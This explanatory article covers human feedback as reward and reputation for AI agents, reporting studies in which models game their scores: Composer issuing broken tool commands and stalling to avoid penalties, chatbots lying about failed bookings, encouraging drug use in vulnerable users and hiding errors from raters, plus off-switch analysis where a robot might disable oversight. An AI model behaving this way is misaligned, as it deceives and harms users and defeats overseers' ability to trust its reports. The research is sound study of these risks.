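# Human feedback as a reputation signal for AI agents, and how agents game their scores

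## What does it mean to count human feedback towards an agent's reward or standing?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as editing code or paying invoices, rather than only answering questions. People who work with agents give feedback when they rate, correct or approve the work, or stop it halfway. Counting this feedback means using it to change the agent's *reward*, which is a number that training pushes the agent to increase, or a number in the record that decides the agent's *standing*. An agent's standing includes which jobs it gets, what it may do without asking and what it earns.

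Human feedback is useful in scoring an agent because people notice mistakes that automatic tests miss. A thumbs-down from a ChatGPT user "usually means something went wrong", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But an agent can also raise its score by influencing the people who give the feedback.

### Kinds of feedback

A *rating* is a person's explicit judgment of an agent's work, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. An *override* is a person stopping, reversing or replacing an agent's action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses more specific terms for overrides: an intervention happens while the agent is still acting, a correction happens afterwards, and an emergency stop halts the agent without showing it what to do instead.

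The survey includes examples of two ways to train an agent on human interventions. Some developers give the agent a negative reward for needing the intervention. Others don't penalise it, and instead train the agent to imitate what the person did after stepping in. An emergency stop gives the agent nothing to imitate, and according to the survey, such stops are too infrequent and carry too little information to train an agent on their own.

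When overrides count towards an agent's reward or standing, reviewers can also grade the agent without meaning to. A reviewer usually stops a payment because it should not go out, without thinking about teaching the agent. Stopping it then both protects the company's money and lowers the agent's score.

People give *approvals* when the agent asks first. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer, because the two should be interpreted differently. A user who presses an optional thumbs button has probably had a very good or a very bad experience. Silence is harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that a designer may read it as agreement, though it may equally mean that nobody looked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing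 tasks to agents, treats silence as agreement in its payment rules, counting a task as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period. It also warns that reviewers who receive too many requests for approval may start approving by habit.

People also give *implicit signals* while doing something else. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion tool on live use, describes a simple one. A suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab. It counts as rejected if the programmer makes some other edit or if ten seconds pass without Tab, even if the programmer only turned away to answer the phone.

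Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tracks slower and more informative user reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns these reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer. In a live comparison after such training, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures come from the company and measure only user reactions, so they cannot show whether the code improved in ways that users overlook.

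### Feedback as reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts how the agent chooses actions to increase the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. To train a language model this way, OpenAI says it gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them according to its reward signals, and updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

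That procedure takes no account of why somebody chose the reward. If thumbs-ups raise the reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour earned them, which may be good work or flattery. This can happen without the agent intending anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) state more generally, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that a system trained to maximise a signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any means it can.

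People cannot score every action by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict their preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each output a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)). Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. Developers then train the agent on these scores, so it learns to maximize predicted rather than actual human approval.

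Companies have since also begun to train models on ordinary users' reactions. Cursor collects reactions to the current version of its Composer model, adjusts the model, runs its tests and can release a new version about every five hours. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI names the ratings as a likely contributor, alongside other changes in the update.

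### Feedback as standing

An agent's standing can change without retraining. A *reputation score* is a number, published or internal, that somebody computes from an agent's record and uses to decide its standing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that a client sets for a particular job, so an agent with an excellent history may still fall short of a client's threshold for high-stakes work. In the paper's scheme, agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with high reputations work with minimal intervention. A sudden drop in an agent's score immediately cancels its access.

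*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes an untested reputation system for markets where agents bid for programming work. An agent's reputation determines which jobs it gets, which data and tools it may use, and how closely someone checks its work. In a hypothetical example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and a newer agent has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. The system favours the newer agent for a new security audit because debugging does not count towards reputation for audits, and expert review counts for more than an automated scan.

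Both proposals relax the checks on agents with good records, which saves effort when the record is deserved. But an agent with an undeserved score also gets more work and fewer checks, and having fewer checks makes the scoring mistake harder to discover.

A reputation score can become a target even when no training algorithm optimises for it. Developers want their agents to win work, so they will tend to keep the versions that score well. An agent that is told to maximise its earnings and has access to the scoring rule can plan its actions to raise its score. A developer can also use the score as a training reward, in which case the same number serves as both the agent's reward and its standing.

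### Goodhart's law and gaming

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin restated the point for accountability in general. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on audit in British universities, gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

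A measure is useful because it usually correlates with something people care about, but selecting hard enough on the measure makes it a less reliable guide to that thing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with success at basketball, so the team passes over better players who are shorter, even though nobody has cheated.

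How much harm comes from optimizing a score depends on the errors in that score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution, but when extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with worse results. Goodhart's law is a warning about what can happen when agents try to raise a score, and we need evidence to tell how far it holds in a given case.

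It helps to distinguish *honest error* in human feedback from gaming. Honest error is a mistake that nobody engineered, such as when a reviewer overrides a correct payment because the supplier's name looks unfamiliar. Williams and colleagues list some common sources. Users like to hear their own views confirmed, they judge before the long-term effects appear, and they often cannot see what an agent did with its tools.

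*Score gaming* is raising a score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. Composer did this in two ways. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This was subtler, since users often need a clarifying question. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the habit through monitoring and changed the reward, and that the rate of edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

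*Feedback gaming* is score gaming in which the agent influences or deceives the people whose feedback counts. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool fails, and the simulated user cannot see the failure but tends to react badly if the assistant mentions it. After training, the assistant would claim that the booking had gone through or try to talk the user out of the trip.

Adding reviewers dilutes random mistakes, but not weaknesses that most reviewers share, such as a liking for agreement or an inability to see the tool's output. Training can find and exploit these shared weaknesses, so an honest error in the feedback can be harmless as long as nobody optimises against it.

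Reviewers can cheat too. A competitor may file false complaints, or one party may pose as many reviewers or many agents (a *Sybil attack*). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines one scoring rule under which a single feedback record is enough to ruin an agent's average.

### Three choices, and an example

The most direct policy is to count the feedback, so that each thumbs-down or override lowers the agent's reward or reputation score. OpenAI and Cursor did this with user reactions in training.

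*Exclusion* means recording the feedback but keeping it out of both the agent's reward and its standing. An override still stops the payment, and engineers can still read the complaints. The score must then rest on *performance-based metrics*, which measure results such as tests passed or tasks completed and include no human verdicts. Agents can game these as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent can build a fine record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

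Feedback can also trigger an *audit*, a check that somebody chooses and carries out independently of the agent, with only the audit's findings counting towards the agent's reward or standing. The dispute rules in *Intelligent AI Delegation* come close to this. A client challenges the work, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on any dispute that software cannot settle, and the ruling decides what happens to the money at stake. An error that surfaces later still changes the agent's reputation score. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, applies a similar rule to emergency freezes. If human adjudicators classify a freeze as a false positive, the agent's reputation does not suffer. A freeze is different from a user's complaint, but either can be mistaken. The drawback is that audits take time and money.

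An operator can combine these policies, for instance by counting ratings towards standing while keeping them out of training.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays up to 100 invoices a day. Ninety are routine and ten are doubtful, perhaps because the supplier's bank details have changed. On its own, the agent would get eight of the doubtful ones wrong. A human reviewer can override a payment before it goes out, and the override corrects it. Each correct payment is worth 1 to the company, and each wrong one costs it 5.

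If the agent is open about its doubts, it flags all 10 doubtful invoices and the reviewer overrides the 8 bad ones. Flagging takes time, so only 95 payments go out that day, all correct. If the agent conceals its doubts, it presents all 100 invoices as routine. The reviewer, who doesn't know where to look, catches only 2 of the errors, and 6 wrong payments go out with the rest.

| | Open agent | Concealing agent |
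|---|---|---|
| Doubtful invoices flagged | 10 | 0 |
| Overrides | 8 | 2 |
| Payments made | 95 | 100 |
| Correct payments | 95 | 94 |
| Wrong payments | 0 | 6 |
| True value to the company | 95 | 94 − (6 × 5) = 64 |

Openness is worth 31 more a day, but the company cannot calculate that figure from its own records, because an overpaid supplier may never mention the error. The same evening, the company can see the number of flags, overrides and payments, and any rating the reviewer gave. It has to base the agent's score on those, or pay someone to look for the wrong payments.

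## Why let ratings and overrides count?

In the invoice example, the reviewer may notice that a supplier's letter looks forged or that the agent's explanation makes no sense. A score that excludes the reviewer's feedback loses this information. Another argument is that sellers do better work when their clients' opinions affect what they earn.

### What people know that logs leave out

Some work is easy to judge but hard to specify. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A formula for a good backflip is awkward to write, so they trained a reward model on a person's choices between pairs of short clips. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Companies later used the same method on chatbots, hiring people to compare replies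 according to written guidelines.

Hired raters may not want what users want, so Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on its users' reactions. Users can mark a reply with a heart emoji, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. Meta could therefore tell fairly well, before releasing a version, whether users would give it more hearts.

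Next they added predicted hearts to the training reward. They trained three versions of the chatbot with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random. Users of the 0.1 version gave 9.7% more hearts than users of the 0 version, and users of the 0.3 version gave 28% more. The share of replies that received a heart rose from 0.1% to about 0.11% and 0.128%, respectively.

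It is less clear that the replies got better. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A separate reward model for helpfulness, trained on the judgments of hired raters, scored the second version 4% lower than the first and the third version 16% lower. The third version also started saying goodbye unnecessarily, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Training on ratings can teach models to treat raters worse than this, but even this harmless case suggests that hearts mostly reflect tone.

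Users' messages are more informative than thumbs and hearts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, the user asked again and gave some feedback on the last answer, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages gave the first kind of feedback, so a system that counts only thumbs and hearts misses nearly all of it.

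To learn from these messages, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers rewritten without the complaint. A stronger language model, judging as the user would, chose the first copy's answers over ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time, against 46.3% for the second copy. On AlpacaEval, a standard test not tied to any particular user, the two copies scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%. This is roughly what we would expect if the complaints contain information about what particular people want, which a general test cannot measure. Ten people also compared the trained model with the one it started from and preferred the trained one 72.6% of the time.

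Much of the feedback was useless or harmful, though. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model rated below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. The model gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filter and only 2.5 without it. They also trained on old conversations rather than live ones, so users had no reason to try to influence the model, and the model could not influence them.

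A rating isn't always needed. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, calculate how likely the same model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the complaint in advance. For each word, the training signal is

log (probability given the complaint / probability without it).

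If the complaint halves the probability of a word, the signal is log ½, or about −0.69, and training makes the word less likely. If the complaint doesn't change the word's probability, the signal is zero. Training on 14,000 conversations raised one small model's AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9. It raised an even smaller model's score from 37.9 to 46.1, but that model got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding prompts. Most of the other gains were at most a point or two.

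Programmers leave a more complete correction, because they need code that runs. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used these corrections to train a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud. When the tool makes a suggestion, their software records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes whatever now stands between those two points as the completion the tool should have offered. A second language model trims that code to a sensible length. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and among users outside the company from 25.0% to 37.6%.

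The Tencent figures compare an earlier model with later ones, without random assignment, and the team was improving its data pipeline throughout. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround. Still, the increase is large, and Cursor also saw gains from using its users' reactions. Cursor turns those reactions into rewards, whereas Dong and colleagues only train their model to write the corrected version, without scoring it on how often people corrected it.

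### When a person steps in

People can often tell that a task is going wrong even if they can't do it well themselves. When they step in may then be more useful than what they do next. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A self-driving car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last second, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

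The usual methods copy the person. In DAgger, a well-known method for training robots, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the robot gets into, and the robot learns to imitate it. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over at will. Both work well when the person is good at the task, but if the operator is clumsy, the robot will learn to be clumsy too.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) takes its reward from interventions alone. The step just before a person takes over gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so completing the task earns no reward. Because the robot maximises its total future reward, it learns to avoid actions that tend to lead to a takeover, including those several steps earlier. In these experiments, future rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an action taken five steps before the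 penalised one still carried a penalty of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

Luo and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, in which a robot hand rotates a pen, a two-legged robot walks and a one-legged robot hops. Software stood in for the human supervisor. One component chose the supervisor's actions, and could be very poor at it, while another judged the robot's actions. If the judging component rated the supervisor's action clearly above the robot's, the supervisor stepped in about 95% of the time, and otherwise about 5% of the time. The table gives the results for the least skilled supervisors. Scores for the pen task are success rates, and scores for the other two are on a scale where a reference expert gets 100.

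| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

So a supervisor that could barely walk trained a robot that walked as well as the expert. When the supervisor stepped in at random moments instead, the walking score fell to 19, which is good evidence that the robot had been learning from the timing of the interventions. Timing mattered less in hopping, where random interventions still led to a score of 75. All the methods started with some recordings of the expert, which probably helped. RLIF's advantage shrinks as supervisors get better. With the best walking supervisor, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers scored 113, slightly above RLIF's 109.

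The method does need a supervisor with good judgment about when to step in. Luo and colleagues kept the supervisor that was weakest at walking and replaced only the component that decided when to intervene. The robot's score dropped from 103 to 67 with a mediocre component and to 34 with a bad one.

Their theoretical result has the same shape. Write V\* for the best achievable total reward, V(act) for what the person would achieve by acting, and V(judge) for what a robot would achieve by following the standard the person judges by. Under their assumptions, RLIF's shortfall from V\* is at most

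min{V\* − V(judge), V\* − V(act)} + δε / (1 − γ).

Here the person is likely to step in when an action is worse than their own choice by more than δ, ε measures how often the robot's choices differ from the person's, and γ is the discount on later rewards. DAgger's corresponding bound has only V\* − V(act) in place of the minimum. RLIF's guarantee is therefore better whenever people judge better than they act.

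A human operator supervised two further tasks on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate. These results are impressive because the reward contains no description of the task. But the operator watched the arm the whole time, so it could avoid interventions almost only by doing the task better, whereas the invoice agent could also avoid them by hiding its uncertainty.

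Leaving the robot alone is informative as well. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that a person is more likely to grab the controls when a robot approaches a glass jar than a plastic one, and likelier still if they expect the robot to hit it. They put the probability of an intervention at

Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

where c is the effort of taking over and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot is about to do, since they have to decide before seeing it. If the person's action is better by exactly c, the probability is 50%. If it is better by c + 1, the probability is 84%. A training algorithm can then work backwards from the interventions, and from the stretches without any, to how the person would have wanted the robot to act.

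MILE seems to need much less data. When Korkmaz and Bıyık compared several methods after 15 practice runs, RLIF was mostly unreliable, though it tied with MILE on inserting a peg. The comparison favours MILE somewhat, because the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula. In a test with a real person and a real robot arm, MILE learned to put a block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each. They did not test RLIF on that task. In a separate study with ten participants, MILE's formula predicted people's interventions better than a neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene.

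RLIF and MILE both learn from a person's interventions, but only RLIF penalizes the robot for being interrupted. MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) uses an intervention to infer what the person wanted.

### The off-switch game

An agent can even have a reason to welcome an override. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the person. U may be negative, and the robot doesn't know what it is. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the person, and it has three options.

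- It can act at once, bypassing the person. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose for now that the person knows U and decides correctly. They allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the best the robot can do is to act if E[U] is positive and switch off if it isn't, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring to the person is the difference:

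E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This difference is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot's beliefs allow U to be either positive or negative, the difference is greater than zero.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the off switch alone and defers to a person, who allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, a gain of 4.

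Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability p, they allow a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

At p = 0.1 this comes to 5, well above the 2 the robot gets by acting alone. At p = 0.4 the two are equal, and beyond that the robot does better by acting alone. The break-even point equals the probability that the robot's own best guess is wrong, and this holds in general. If the action is good with probability q, where q is at least one half, acting is worth 10(2q − 1) and deferring is worth 10(q − p). Deferring is better whenever p is less than 1 − q, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. For example, a robot that is 95% sure should defer only to somebody who errs less than 5% of the time.

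A fixed error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person gets an action worth +10 or −10 wrong about 12% of the time, and an action worth +1 or −1 wrong about 45% of the time. Their example of someone a machine should not defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

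In this game, an override is evidence about U and carries no penalty. A switch-off is worth 0 because that is the value of not doing the action, and the robot would get the same 0 by switching itself off. Deferring is worthwhile because the person's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. The argument therefore supports an agent that lets people override it and learns from their decisions, but it doesn't support subtracting points from the agent's score for each override.

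It also depends on the robot being unsure of U. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and will bypass a person who might make a mistake. But making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

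The argument has two more serious limits. First, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in the game. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. Second, the game assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. An agent trained to get high ratings may value the ratings themselves, in which case the argument no longer applies.

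### Reputation when clients cannot watch the work

The economic argument for ratings is that they give sellers an incentive to work carefully. A seller whose customers cannot watch the work and will never come back is tempted to skimp, because careful work costs more and customers pay before finding out how good it is. Customers who expect this will offer less or stay away, which hurts honest sellers too. A public record of past customers' ratings helps because careless work then lowers what the seller can earn in the future.

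Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues set out the conditions for a reputation system to work in *Reputation Systems* (2000), when eBay was the best-known example. Sellers must expect to keep trading under the same name, somebody must collect buyers' feedback and show it to later buyers, and those later buyers must pay attention to it. Nobody has to observe the work itself, as long as buyers eventually discover its quality and report it.

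Sellers with good reputations might get higher prices because they have better goods or write better descriptions. To isolate the effect of reputation, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, published in 2006 as *The Value of Reputation on eBay*. An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and others under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name. Since the same man was selling equivalent postcards, the premium must have come from the reputation.

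A rough calculation shows when such a premium would keep a seller honest. Suppose a job costs the client 100, skimping saves the seller 20, and a good record adds 8 to the price of every job. If clients always notice and report bad work, and one report permanently ends the premium, a seller who skimps gains 20 once and loses 8 on each later job. Skimping therefore loses money for a seller who expects at least three more jobs. If clients notice only one bad job in ten, the expected loss falls to 0.8 per later job, and skimping loses money only for a seller who expects more than 25 more jobs.

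One bad report may well not destroy the 8% premium that buyers paid for a long good history. In a second part of the eBay experiment, one or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay new sellers.

Ratings are useful for judging AI agents because they can reflect faults that appear after delivery. A client who hires an agent to repair some software may be unable to check every line, and the repair may pass every test. A month later, the client knows whether the program keeps crashing. If the agent's score includes that client's rating, the next client can benefit from the experience, and the agent's developer has a financial reason to fix the problem. The market for programming agents that Chishti and colleagues propose relies on this incentive. But reputation may not discipline an AI agent as it does a postcard dealer, partly because the agent's owner might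 easily register it under a new name.

Ratings also cannot punish faults that clients never discover, such as the concealing agent's wrong payments in the invoice example.

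## How do agents trained on ratings learn to manipulate the people who rate them?

Since training strengthens whatever earns good ratings, learning to mislead people can start by accident. The agent only has to produce a few misleading replies that get better ratings than its honest ones.

### When raters see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training does when raters can't see everything the agent did. In its simplest example, an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log. If the installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or send it somewhere the user won't look. A log without errors could therefore mean the agent left the system alone or hid a failure.

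Suppose an untouched system is worth 0 to the user, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user will take longer to find the problem. A user who sees a clean log and suspects a hidden failure with probability 10% will value the result at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. That is 4.4 points better than the visible error, so by the usual formula for comparisons the user will prefer the clean log about 99% of the time. Hiding the error improves the agent's expected rating unless the user thinks that more than five in six clean logs conceal a failure.

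Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let G be the true value of what the agent did, and let G_obs be the value a rater expects after seeing only part of it. Given enough comparisons, a reward model learns G_obs instead of G. The two differ by the rater's mistakes:

G_obs = G + overestimate − underestimate.

If the agent with the highest average G_obs has a lower average G than the best possible agent, raters must overestimate it more than they would the best agent, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call increasing the overestimates *deceptive inflation*, as the hidden error does. They call sacrificing real value to reduce the underestimates *overjustification*. An agent might do this by cluttering the log with details that make its work look thorough.

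The proof assumes that people judge sensibly from what they see. The problem would disappear if a rater knew exactly how the agent behaves, because the rater would then know how far to trust its clean logs. But a rater who knew that much would have little need to rate the agent. A designer who knew what raters believe about the behavior they can't see could try to correct the ratings for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this correction sometimes recovers the true values, but that in other cases no number of comparisons is enough.

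Their analysis doesn't cover agents that report on their own work. In the log example, the agent can hide evidence but can't tell the user that the installation succeeded. Chatbots can make such claims, and experiments from the same year tested whether training on ratings would teach them to do so falsely.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, then used the new version to generate the next round of conversations. They repeated this process until the ratings levelled off.

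They did this in four settings. In the first, users asked a chatbot therapist to support a harmful habit, such as gambling or taking drugs. In the second, users wanted advice on whether to try something harmful. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the fourth, users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed.

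Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except in some of its advice. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. The therapy chatbot told a chef who had previously overdosed that a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. The advice chatbot played down the danger of skipping medication after an organ transplant, and the political chatbot agreed with users however extreme their views were.

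The booking agent lied even though the tool's error messages included an instruction not to give false information. Sometimes it ignored the failure and kept asking the user for more details. Its users, who were not especially gullible, couldn't see the failure and rated the agent poorly for mentioning it. The agent in the invoice example would face the same incentive if its reviewer disliked hearing about doubtful payments.

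The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

### Finding the users who reward harm

Not everyone in therapy will reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Notes attached to each conversation described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

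The ratings of the other 98% of users protect the vulnerable 2% only if the chatbot cannot tell the two groups apart. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anybody else. A chatbot that gave everyone harmful replies would lose an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points per conversation, so training would discourage them. But a chatbot that can identify vulnerable users can give harmful replies only to them, gaining a point with each and losing nothing with the rest.

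A chatbot can learn to use almost any difference between users to choose whom to manipulate. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to be harmful to people who liked red. In another version, both groups had the same opening information, so the chatbot had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users, so its mistakes also hurt people who would never have rewarded the harmful behaviour.

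In a post about the experiments, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. A model needs enough examples to learn from, and a large service can supply them even if vulnerable users are rare. Using paid raters is somewhat safer, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge a given reply and so can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. An agent that has worked for the same client for months can more easily learn that client's particular weaknesses.

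### Filters and safety training

Standard safety tests missed most of this manipulation. One test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes a model's accuracy on quiz questions, with higher scores being worse. Williams and colleagues report that the chatbot scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with a group of users of whom 2% were vulnerable. Its score on a test of toxic language fell from 0.12 to 0.10. Nothing in the tests identified the user as vulnerable, so the chatbot behaved normally.

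The researchers also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to prevent harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the test scores, lowering the quiz score to 0.06 and the toxicity score to 0.04. A company relying on these tests would have concluded that the chatbot was safer than the original.

They also tried using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. In therapy, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and almost all of them by the end, yet the chatbot still learned to be harmful. Williams and colleagues think it learned from the mild conversations that remained, in which slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings, and extrapolated to replies that the filter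 would have blocked.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent instead learned to talk users out of booking. It suggested to a user interested in a film festival that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. Although the researchers had told the filter that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, this tactic was harder to catch because a sincere assistant might say the same thing.

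Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable check. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot write private notes before answering. The notes occasionally described exploiting a user, but much more often they gave reasons why the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the researchers wrote in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the chatbot wrote in its notes that the doctors were wrong. Such notes may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but an auditor who looked only for malicious plans would have missed most of these cases.

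### How much can simulated users prove?

Another language model simulated all the users in these experiments, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit that model's quirks. Some of the settings also encouraged manipulation. The booking tool never worked, and users who took the harmful advice had a good experience and could reward the chatbot for it later in the conversation. Feedback was also unusually plentiful. An eighth of all conversations received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas about one reply in a thousand gets a heart on Meta's chatbot.

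Williams and colleagues reply that they were testing whether such behaviour can emerge, and make no claim about how common it is. Since 2% of users were enough for it to emerge, their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful replies. This seems a reasonable assumption, even if few replies are rated. If one reply in a thousand gets a rating and one rater in fifty is vulnerable, a billion replies will still produce 20,000 ratings from vulnerable people.

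But the reply doesn't cover commercial systems, where ratings are usually one reward among several. The therapy chatbot was rewarded only by its users. Rewards for accuracy or safety might outweigh the gains from exploiting a few people, or they might only lead the agent to use subtler methods, as the filter did in the booking setting. The booking result raises more concern about agents because any user, not just an unusual minority, may reward an agent for concealing a failure they can't see.

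### Experiments with real evaluators

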